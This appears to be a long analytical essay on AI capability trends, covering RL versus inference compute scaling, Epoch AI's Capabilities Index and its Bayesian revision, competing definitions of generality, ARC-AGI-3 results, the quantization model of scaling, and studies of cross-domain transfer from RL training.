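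Ord then compares the two halves of OpenAI's o1 chart. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it by roughly half as many points. Ord concludes that RL compute must grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute. That figure is rounded, and calculating directly from the scores read from the charts gives about 4,000-fold for o1 and about 7,000-fold for o3.

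According to Ord, a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step between successive numbered GPT models up to GPT-4, improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. By the same rule, matching that improvement would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. If so, future gains from RL training would come mostly from longer answers, which developers would have to pay for every time someone used the model.

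In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that where a model can solve a task at all, longer answers are often a cheaper way to improve than more RL. But RL also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any number of tokens. Epoch also doubts the figure of 10,000, because it depends on a few points in charts without numbers and because better methods can change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as fast as a common earlier one, and if the slope of OpenAI's curve doubled, the factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100. The comparison is only suggestive, because Khatri and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale than OpenAI.

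Meta found that a model's answers do not have to keep getting longer during RL. It penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning, and on some tests the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again as it improved further.

### How long the extra cost lasts

An AI ability that is expensive at first may become cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold over the eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability generally falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, through smaller models, shorter reasoning, better software and cheaper chips.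 It warns that this trend may be somewhat exaggerated, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work.

The total cost can still rise if people give AI systems larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes this from paying more for the same work. A model uses more tokens to write a whole program than to correct a single line, just as a programmer would need more time. Redwood Research estimates that the best models cost about 3 percent as much as a person on the longest tasks the models complete half the time, and that this share has not risen as those tasks have grown longer.

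Ord is probably right that much of the early gain from reasoning models came through longer answers. The evidence that this permanently raises the cost of running models is weaker, at least for any fixed task. Longer answers do raise the cost of the hardest current work. Epoch AI expects the shortage of compute to make the best models more expensive to use for long agent tasks, but it also expects smaller models to catch up quickly with what the best models can do today.

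### RL's share of training compute

In early 2025, RL accounted for a small share of training compute. DeepSeek used about 100,000 chip-hours of RL for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 percent of the model's pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimated that RL phases typically used 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. The largest training run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, had used more than 10^26 FLOP.

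RL's share of training compute then rose quickly. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart in which, as Ord reads it, RL used as much compute as pretraining. If half of Epoch's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 was RL, that phase was at least 250 times larger than typical RL phases earlier in the year. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equal compute for RL and pretraining but were probably close.

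None of the largest developers appears to have published the share of training compute it spent on RL for a 2026 model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on a marketing blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, spent more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. The article claims that the same is now true of the leading laboratories, but its evidence is indirect. Cursor's ratio is weak evidence about them, because RL compute can easily exceed pretraining compute when the base model is modest. A share between a few tenths and somewhat more than half would fit what is known, but this is a guess.

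There is better evidence that training after pretraining produced large gains in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that o1 far outperformed GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, without much more training compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the GPT-4o base, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from later training alone. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to check this. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* also concludes that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

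### Was the rapid growth a one-time catch-up?

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* argued in 2025 that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months. The largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year, and RL would have to slow to that rate once it took up most of a run. If RL started at 10^24 FLOP and the largest run at 10^26, and RL grew tenfold every four months, it would catch up with the largest run in about ten months.

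When RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by about 9 percent. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5. On a log-linear curve, each tenfold increase brings the same gain in performance. If growth in RL compute slowed from tenfold every four months to fourfold a year, there would be only 0.6 tenfold increases a year instead of three, so the gains from RL compute alone would arrive about five times more slowly.

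*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, applies this reasoning to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need. The length of task that models complete half the time had been doubling about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every 7 months before. The post predicts a return to the slower rate in 2026 or 2027. The catch-up would still have a lasting effect, because two years at the faster rate would leave models able to do tasks about ten times as long as two years at the slower rate would. The post also says that progress might speed up instead, for example if AI systems began to help substantially with research.

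Commenters noticed that growth in the length of tasks models complete 80 percent of the time seemed to have returned to its older rate after o3. They also said some METR staff suspected that the newest estimates for the 50 percent measure were noisy. This is too little evidence to date a slowdown, and METR's tasks mostly involve programming, where developers have concentrated their RL.

The argument about compute is convincing, because RL compute is part of total compute and cannot grow faster than the total for long. It is less certain that capability must slow too. A developer can improve the training method, write new problems or start from a better base model. Meta says it can now match its previous model's capabilities with less than a tenth of the pretraining compute, which gives RL a stronger starting point for the same money. But these improvements would have to make up for most of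 a fivefold slowdown, and some, such as writing good problems with reliable checks, may become harder to scale.

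## What generality is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming can make a model much better at both and leave it about as good as before at everything else. Whether this makes the model more general depends on how one defines generality.

### A definition and the choices behind it

Generality is the range of tasks that a system can do at a stated level. Expressing it as a number requires a set of tasks, a weight for each task and a threshold score. If the weights add up to 1, generality is the total weight of the tasks on which the system reaches the threshold. The table shows three hypothetical systems tested on five equally weighted tasks.

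| System | Scores (%) | Best score | Average | Generality at 50% | Generality at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 99, 10, 5, 5, 5 | 99 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All-rounder | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Uneven system | 95, 90, 85, 40, 10 | 95 | 64 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The uneven system has the highest average, but the all-rounder is more general if 50 percent is good enough. At a threshold of 80 percent, the all-rounder has no generality. The choice of tasks matters just as much, because splitting programming into ten tasks while leaving cooking as one gives programming ten times the weight.

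Peak performance is the best score in a row of the table, whatever the other scores are. The ability to learn is how quickly the scores rise with practice. A language model whose parameters no longer change can be very broad and still learn nothing lasting from its users. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing it. A thermostat runs for years without supervision but does only one thing, while a chatbot may handle thousands of subjects but wait for instructions after every answer.

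### Four accounts

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided choosing tasks by including every environment that a computer program can produce. An environment is anything that takes the system's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game. The intelligence of a system π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ. V is the total reward the system can expect to collect in an environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments get more weight. One with a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit program.

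Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The weights also depend on the programming language, and if a different language shortens the program for one environment by ten bits, that environment's weight rises about a thousandfold. Simple environments dominate the sum, so learning medicine could add almost nothing to a system's score, while mastering toy puzzles could add a lot. The definition avoids human bias about which tasks matter, but most people who ask how general a system is want to know about tasks that matter to humans.

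François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to measuring skill at all, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the practice it has had since. Someone who plays a new card game well after two rounds does better by this measure than a program that needs a million rounds, even if the program ends up stronger. Chollet therefore measures the ability to learn, averaged over a range of tasks.

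*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper on artificial general intelligence by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates performance and breadth separately in a grid. The performance levels run from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman", better than everyone. Breadth is either narrow or general, where general means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rates autonomy on another scale. Separating these three ideas helps prevent confusion between them, but the grid can't show whether one general system is broader than another, which any claim that generality is growing requires us to know.

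Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compared AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas taken from a psychological theory of human abilities. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and each is worth 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. The scores for each area are more informative than the total, because GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

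### Hard cases

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human at all three. It counts as superhuman and narrow in the grid. This is clearly right for the trained networks, since each plays only one game, but the learning procedure is more general because it worked for all three. The procedure can get some credit for this generality under Chollet's measure, but not much, because it needed millions of practice games, while a person would need a few hundred to play decently.

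AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. It would score zero on the profile of Hendrycks and colleagues because it can't read the questions. That score is correct for a measure of generality, but it doesn't mean AlphaFold isn't useful.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is nearly the reverse. It could attempt to translate, summarize and answer questions on any subject without separate training for each task, but it did most of these badly. It was very general if generality means attempting any request, but had almost no generality if it means doing tasks well enough to satisfy an employer. Later models have improved largely by doing passably, and then well, what GPT-2 could already attempt, so much of what people call growing generality is performance rising past successive thresholds.

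Generality is hardest to measure in current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on Tier 4, the most difficult part of FrontierMath. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them lead its general index of capability. Presumably few of Epoch's employees could solve many Tier 4 problems. GPT-5's abilities were uneven in a simpler way. It could pass a mathematics exam but could not by itself remember what a user had told it a week earlier, which a child can do.

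The grid would have to put such a model in a single row. In a sum like Legg and Hutter's, the model's strength in mathematics would offset its forgetting. Only a profile shows both, so it is the best of the four accounts for this purpose, even though its ten areas and equal weights are conventions.

### One number for many benchmarks

A profile requires testing every system on the same benchmarks, which doesn't happen in practice. Developers test new models on new benchmarks, and old benchmarks soon stop being useful. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, and most recent models would get nearly full marks on the tests of 2019. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to put all the results on one scale, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth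 of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if each shares some with a third model.

The method comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

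| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Suppose a new model scores 59 percent on WeirdML, which corresponds to an ECI of 150, and 48 percent on ARC-AGI, which corresponds to 145. If both benchmarks are equally noisy, each is weighted by the square of its slope. ARC-AGI is steeper and gets about seven times the weight of WeirdML, so the best estimate is about 145.6. A model whose scores both corresponded to 145.6 would get the same estimate, so the ECI doesn't show that this model did relatively better on WeirdML.

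Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so the fitting program estimates them together with the capabilities by searching for the values that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. A benchmark comes out as difficult if even models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. Differences in difficulty explain why GPT-5 mini, which has an ECI of 142 in Epoch AI's data, scored 78 percent on a mock version of the AIME competition but only 19 percent on FrontierMath. Both test mathematics, but FrontierMath is much harder.

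The data do not determine the scale. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves every expected score unchanged, and so does adding ten to every capability and difficulty. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

### The revision of November 2026

The original index used least squares, which gives a single best value for each quantity. To estimate the uncertainty, Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability away from its best value until the fit became 5 percent worse. The resulting range gives a sense of how tightly the data constrain that capability, but the 5 percent threshold is arbitrary and the range does not correspond to a clear probability.

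On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI replaced this with a Bayesian version that keeps the same formula for the expected score. The new method starts with wide, flat ranges for capability and difficulty, then draws thousands of sets of values. Sets that explain the scores better are drawn more often. A model's ECI is its average over these draws, and its 90 percent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent. Two models can be compared directly by counting how often the first has the higher capability. This is more reliable than checking whether their intervals overlap, because an error in a benchmark's difficulty may shift both models in the same direction.

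The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It assumes that the noise shrinks towards the ends of the scale:

standard deviation = 2 × σ × √(m × (1 − m))

where m is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise at 50 percent. With σ at 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90 percent and 2 points at 99 percent.

Even so, high scores give less information about capability, because the curve is flatter there. The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with its own simple model. A score of 50 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 percent implies 176, give or take 4. The uncertainty is 5.3 times larger at 95 percent because the curve is 5.3 times flatter there. With Epoch's assumption of shrinking noise, it would be only 2.3 times larger, so the loss of information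 depends a good deal on how one models the noise.

For the same reason, Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. A model that scored above 90 percent on nearly every test would have no ECI until there were harder tests.

Epoch fixed the values of the two anchor models, so those values have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The intervals are valid only if the formula is right and the scores were obtained honestly. They don't measure how different the index would be if Epoch had chosen other benchmarks.

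### How much the common factor explains

A single number for each model's capability predicts its benchmark scores fairly well, which would not happen if abilities in different subjects were unrelated. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.71, which means that capability, difficulty and slope together accounted for 71 percent of the variation in scores between models. The average was 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 results. The capability number also accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which were not part of the fit. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Scores on individual benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62 percent of that variation.

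These figures probably overstate how much the common factor explains. The predictions come from a fit to the same scores, so they would be somewhat less accurate on new ones. The sample also ranges from weak models to GPT-5, and over that range nearly all scores improve together. Among the ten best models, whose capabilities differed by no more than a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, there was far less common variation and the differences between subjects mattered more.

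A common factor also doesn't prove that there is one underlying ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Newer models likewise have more compute, better data and better methods than older ones, which could raise many separate abilities at once.

Models also show some specialisation that the common factor does not explain. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

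Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 might score 160 in mathematics, which means it does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The indices are useful for measuring how uneven a model's abilities are compared with those of other models. They can't show that AI systems as a group are better at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch scales all the indices to the same level.

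### Height, breadth and the missing unit

The same limitation affects the general index, and it is the main objection to using the ECI as a measure of generality. The ECI does not reflect a weakness that all models share, however serious it is. If every model fails a task that any ten-year-old can do, the fit assigns the task a very high difficulty and does not lower any model's capability score. If all models then improved at mathematics and programming but stayed equally bad at that task, the index would rise even though their breadth had not changed.

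How much this matters depends on which benchmarks are included. Epoch aims for diverse, economically valuable and widely used tests, but each must produce a score between 0 and 1, and a model needs scores on only a handful of them to qualify. Such tests are much easier to write for mathematics and programming than for managing a project or comforting a patient. Adding many hard programming tests would favour models that are best at programming. Developers can also train specifically for the benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) do this more aggressively than others.

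A rising ECI score does indicate some breadth, because the index covers dozens of benchmarks and a model cannot raise its score far by mastering one. The common factor also probably would not predict METR's time horizons so well if it were only skill at exams. But METR's tasks mostly involve programming too, so this supports the index as a measure of technical ability more than as a measure of generality.

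The scale also has no natural unit. In the 2025 version, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, 35 to 46 percent higher than the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the current scale it is 15 percent higher, although the models have not changed. Percentage differences in ECI are therefore meaningless. According to Epoch AI, absolute differences are meaningful, and a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

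Whether equal gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are equal gains in capability depends on the index's formula, which treats a rise from 50 to 73 percent on a benchmark as the same gain as a rise from 88 to 95 percent. A differently shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and would put different distances between the models. The answer also depends on which measure of capability one cares about. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that held across the whole scale, and a score of 100 corresponded to a horizon of one second, a rise from 100 to 110 would lengthen the horizon to four seconds, while a rise from 140 to 150 would lengthen it from 256 seconds to 1,024. The second rise would add 256 times as many seconds as the first for the same 10 points.

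Neither scale is the true one, and the order of the models is much more certain than the distances between them. Epoch AI states that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A statement like this describes a change of pace on this particular scale.

### Uneven performance across domains

Time horizons use a unit that means the same thing in different fields, so they can show a weakness that all models share. In July 2025 METR compared several domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. The best models of the time had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required them to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons were growing at similar rates, doubling every few months in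 most domains, so computer use was improving but not catching up.

At one doubling every four months, a gap of 40 to 100 times is a delay of only about two years. The size of the gap is uncertain because, for most of these benchmarks, METR had to estimate how long the tasks would take a person.

These figures are old for a field moving this fast. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's own results, and a score can't be converted into a time horizon without knowing how long the tasks take people. Models are probably less helpless at computer use than they were in 2025, but the scores don't show whether the gap with mathematics has closed.

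### Novel tasks

None of this tests how well a system copes with something it has not practised, which is what Chollet had in mind. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closest. Chollet co-founded the organisation to continue the puzzle benchmark he published in 2019. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions. The system has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. People can solve all the environments. The best AI model scored 0.5 percent at release, by the Foundation's revised figures, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July.

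In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day. The Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 62.7 percent with its standard harness and 99.9 percent with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. A harness is the program that passes the state of the game to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. MindStudio, a software company, says in a blog post that testing with the adapter arguably reflects real use if OpenAI's products normally preserve a model's reasoning between steps. But OpenAI's launch chart compares the 99.9 percent with the scores of older models that were tested under less favourable conditions, so 62.7 percent is the right figure for comparing models.

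The 37-point difference between the two scores is larger than Claude Opus 5's entire score two months earlier. If the adapter only helps the model keep track of what it has tried, it adds no knowledge of the games, and the higher score fairly describes what the complete system can do. In that case, generality is a property of the model and its harness together. This also changes how to interpret a profile like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, because the software around a model can supply some of the memory the model lacks.

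Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted on OpenAI's launch page, says that Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline in 96 percent of the levels. He calls this a meaningful step change, both in solving tasks in new environments and in learning efficiently how to solve them. The Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and the benchmark can't establish this because its environments are small and self-contained.

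Results may differ on longer tasks. In July, two months before Astra, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve through experience. Epoch AI found that they struggled to do so. That result may already be out of date, since the early ARC-AGI-3 scores were out of date within months.

Keeping a test unfamiliar to the models it measures is also hard. The Foundation can hide the environments it uses for scoring, but the type of game has been public knowledge since March, and a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. Under Chollet's measure, that practice would count as experience and lower the result. Outsiders can't make this correction because they don't know what Astra was trained on.

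## How breadth grows from training and whether it drives further gains

A model trained on thousands of small puzzle games will get better at them, but its breadth grows only if the practice also helps with other tasks. Amodei believes this happens once the training material is varied enough, and his main evidence is a change he saw at OpenAI between GPT-1 and GPT-2.

### From fan fiction to the web

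GPT-1 was trained on about a billion words of literary text, which Amodei remembers as fan fiction. He told Patel that OpenAI also measured how well its models predicted other kinds of text, and that getting better at stories did not help much with those. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Models trained on such broad text began to do things nobody had trained them for. For example, given a list of houses with floor areas and prices, a model would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression. Amodei thinks RL is repeating this history. Developers started with mathematics competitions, moved on to programming and are now adding many other tasks. He expects the results to generalise as the range of tasks widens.

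GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, so comparing the two models can't separate the effect of size from the effect of broader training text.

Patel raised an objection to Amodei, based loosely on the views of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL. Companies now build separate RL environments, which are practice tasks with a scoring rule, to teach models to use Excel, PowerPoint or a web browser. A system that learned as people do wouldn't need special training for each program. If models can already learn on the fly, as Amodei says they can, it is odd that companies pay for these environments.

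Amodei replied that the environments are a sample of tasks, not a full list of what a model should learn, just as pretraining doesn't show a model every possible sentence. He admitted that efficiency is a puzzle, since models need trillions of tokens and people learn from far fewer words. He suggested that pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a brain starts with a lot of structure while a network starts with random weights.

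*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, gives the sceptics' side of this puzzle. Its author passed a driving test after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks scaling language models won't be enough to reach human-level AI. But slow learning is a different problem from narrow learning. A system that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person can still become broad if someone funds the practice, and the article's author found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

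The reply leaves open whether training on some tasks improves others. Amodei is right if it does, but if each environment improves only the skill it trains, then breadth grows no faster than the list of environments, and Patel is right. Researchers can test this, but it helps to know first how ordinary training produces breadth.

### Skills in order of usefulness

The quantization model, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed, treats a model's knowledge as a long list of separate skills, or quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a rule such as how to continue a numbered list. The theory makes three assumptions. A network has either learned a skill or it hasn't. It learns the skills in order of how often they help with prediction. And the frequencies follow a power law, so that the skill at position k is useful with probability

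p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that α is 1, that every skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it applies, and that the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the most common skill takes 100 steps, the model develops like this:

| Skills learned | Frequency of the latest skill | Removable loss that remains | Steps so far |
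|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 39% | 100 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 5.8% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 0.60% | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 0.061% | 100 million |

The model learns each skill abruptly, but there are so many skills that the total loss falls smoothly. The remaining loss is proportional to n^(−α) after n skills, and to S^(−α/(α + 1)) after S training steps. When α = 1, for example, learning ten times as many skills takes a hundred times as many steps and reduces the loss to about a tenth.

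If this is right, more training iterations directly increase breadth, because the model learns skills in order of how often the training text requires them, and longer training reaches the rarer ones. No number of steps would have taught GPT-1 a skill that the fan fiction in its data never required. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, which builds a formula on this theory, assumes that repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so the number of skills depends on both the size of the model and the amount of distinct text.

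Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open language models, which is much smaller than the α in the example. With that value, doubling the number of skills removes less than 6 percent of the removable loss, and halving that loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. Kaplan and colleagues got a similar exponent from a formula without a floor, but the refitted Chinchilla formula has a floor and an exponent of 0.35 for model size. With 0.35, halving the removable loss takes only about seven times as many skills. Estimating the number of skills from a loss curve therefore requires knowing where the floor is.

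### Evidence for and against the skill list

The theory works on data designed to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each of which required determining whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss fell smoothly.

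The test on language is less convincing. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, on the assumption that similar gradients indicate the same skill. The group sizes should have followed a power law with a slope of −1.08, but the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Most groups consisted of predictions of a single token, so their sizes could partly reflect word frequencies, which follow a power law anyway. Loss on most tokens also fell gradually as models grew, not in one jump. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to most tokens depending on several skills, but they also call the all-or-nothing assumption probably their riskiest.

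A smooth loss curve alone is not evidence for the theory. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed one. Language may still have a power law of skills, but the loss would probably look much the same without it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers a rival explanation based on two statistical properties of text.

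*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the theory also usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. The same error appears with the refitted Chinchilla formula. From the formula's exponent of 0.348 for model size, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.258 for training length, but the fitted value is 0.366. One possible reason is that skills are not independent, so learning one speeds up the next. Researchers still use the theory as a simple starting point. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, extends it to explain why more expressive network designs should improve faster with scale.

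In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on the order of learning. They tested saved copies of open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder reasoning. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

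Two models trained on very different text, one mostly code and the other mostly ordinary language, learned tasks in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.87. If only a task's frequency in the training text mattered, the orders would differ more, so difficulty probably matters too. Liu and colleagues also built composite tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. Models learned the composite no earlier than either part in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in three. The similarity between models fell sharply when Liu and colleagues measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, so the regular order is partly a result of using a fixed threshold.

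### What carries over from RL

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most complete test of transfer between subjects. They used RL to train separate copies of one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, each on 5,000 problems from a single subject. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first training step to the last.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
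|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any of the four subjects improved the model's performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Performance on logic and puzzles each barely improved without training on that subject. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, so almost any RL could bring out what it had learned.

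Some of this transfer may be less impressive than it looks. The science test has four options per question, so guessing should score 25 percent. The untrained model scored about 10 percent, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6 percent, which is still worse than guessing. A model could make that gain by learning to finish its answers in the right format, without getting better at science.

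Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tried to rule this out by training until scores stopped rising, well after a model should have learned the format. They used 3,000 problems from each of six subjects and models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. At both sizes, models got better at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but to get better at logic, predicting a program's output or reading tables, they needed training on those same tasks. Selecting harder training problems raised scores within a subject but reduced transfer to others, so a developer who aims for the top score in mathematics may give up some breadth.

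The training method matters too. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics hadn't improved elsewhere. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in two ways, by RL and by imitating worked solutions from a larger model. Some of the scores outside mathematics, in percent, were:

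| Test | Before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

RL on mathematics alone improved programming by 11 points and did not harm instruction-following, while imitation training damaged both. Across the four reasoning tests outside mathematics, the RL model's average rose from 30 to 51 percent. The paper gives 60, which doesn't match its own scores. About two thirds of the rise came from the planning test, where imitation training did even better, so the base model may have had a simple problem with that test that either kind of training fixed.

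Other studies found less transfer, or none. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), RL on mathematics helped with other mathematics tests but not readily with programming, science or logic, and 14-billion-parameter models got worse at a logic puzzle as training went on. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that scores on general reasoning and programming held steady or rose slightly. According to *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the gains from a standard RL method on two programming benchmarks did not carry over to other programming benchmarks. Methods that learn mainly from failed attempts did better, though the paper promotes one of them.

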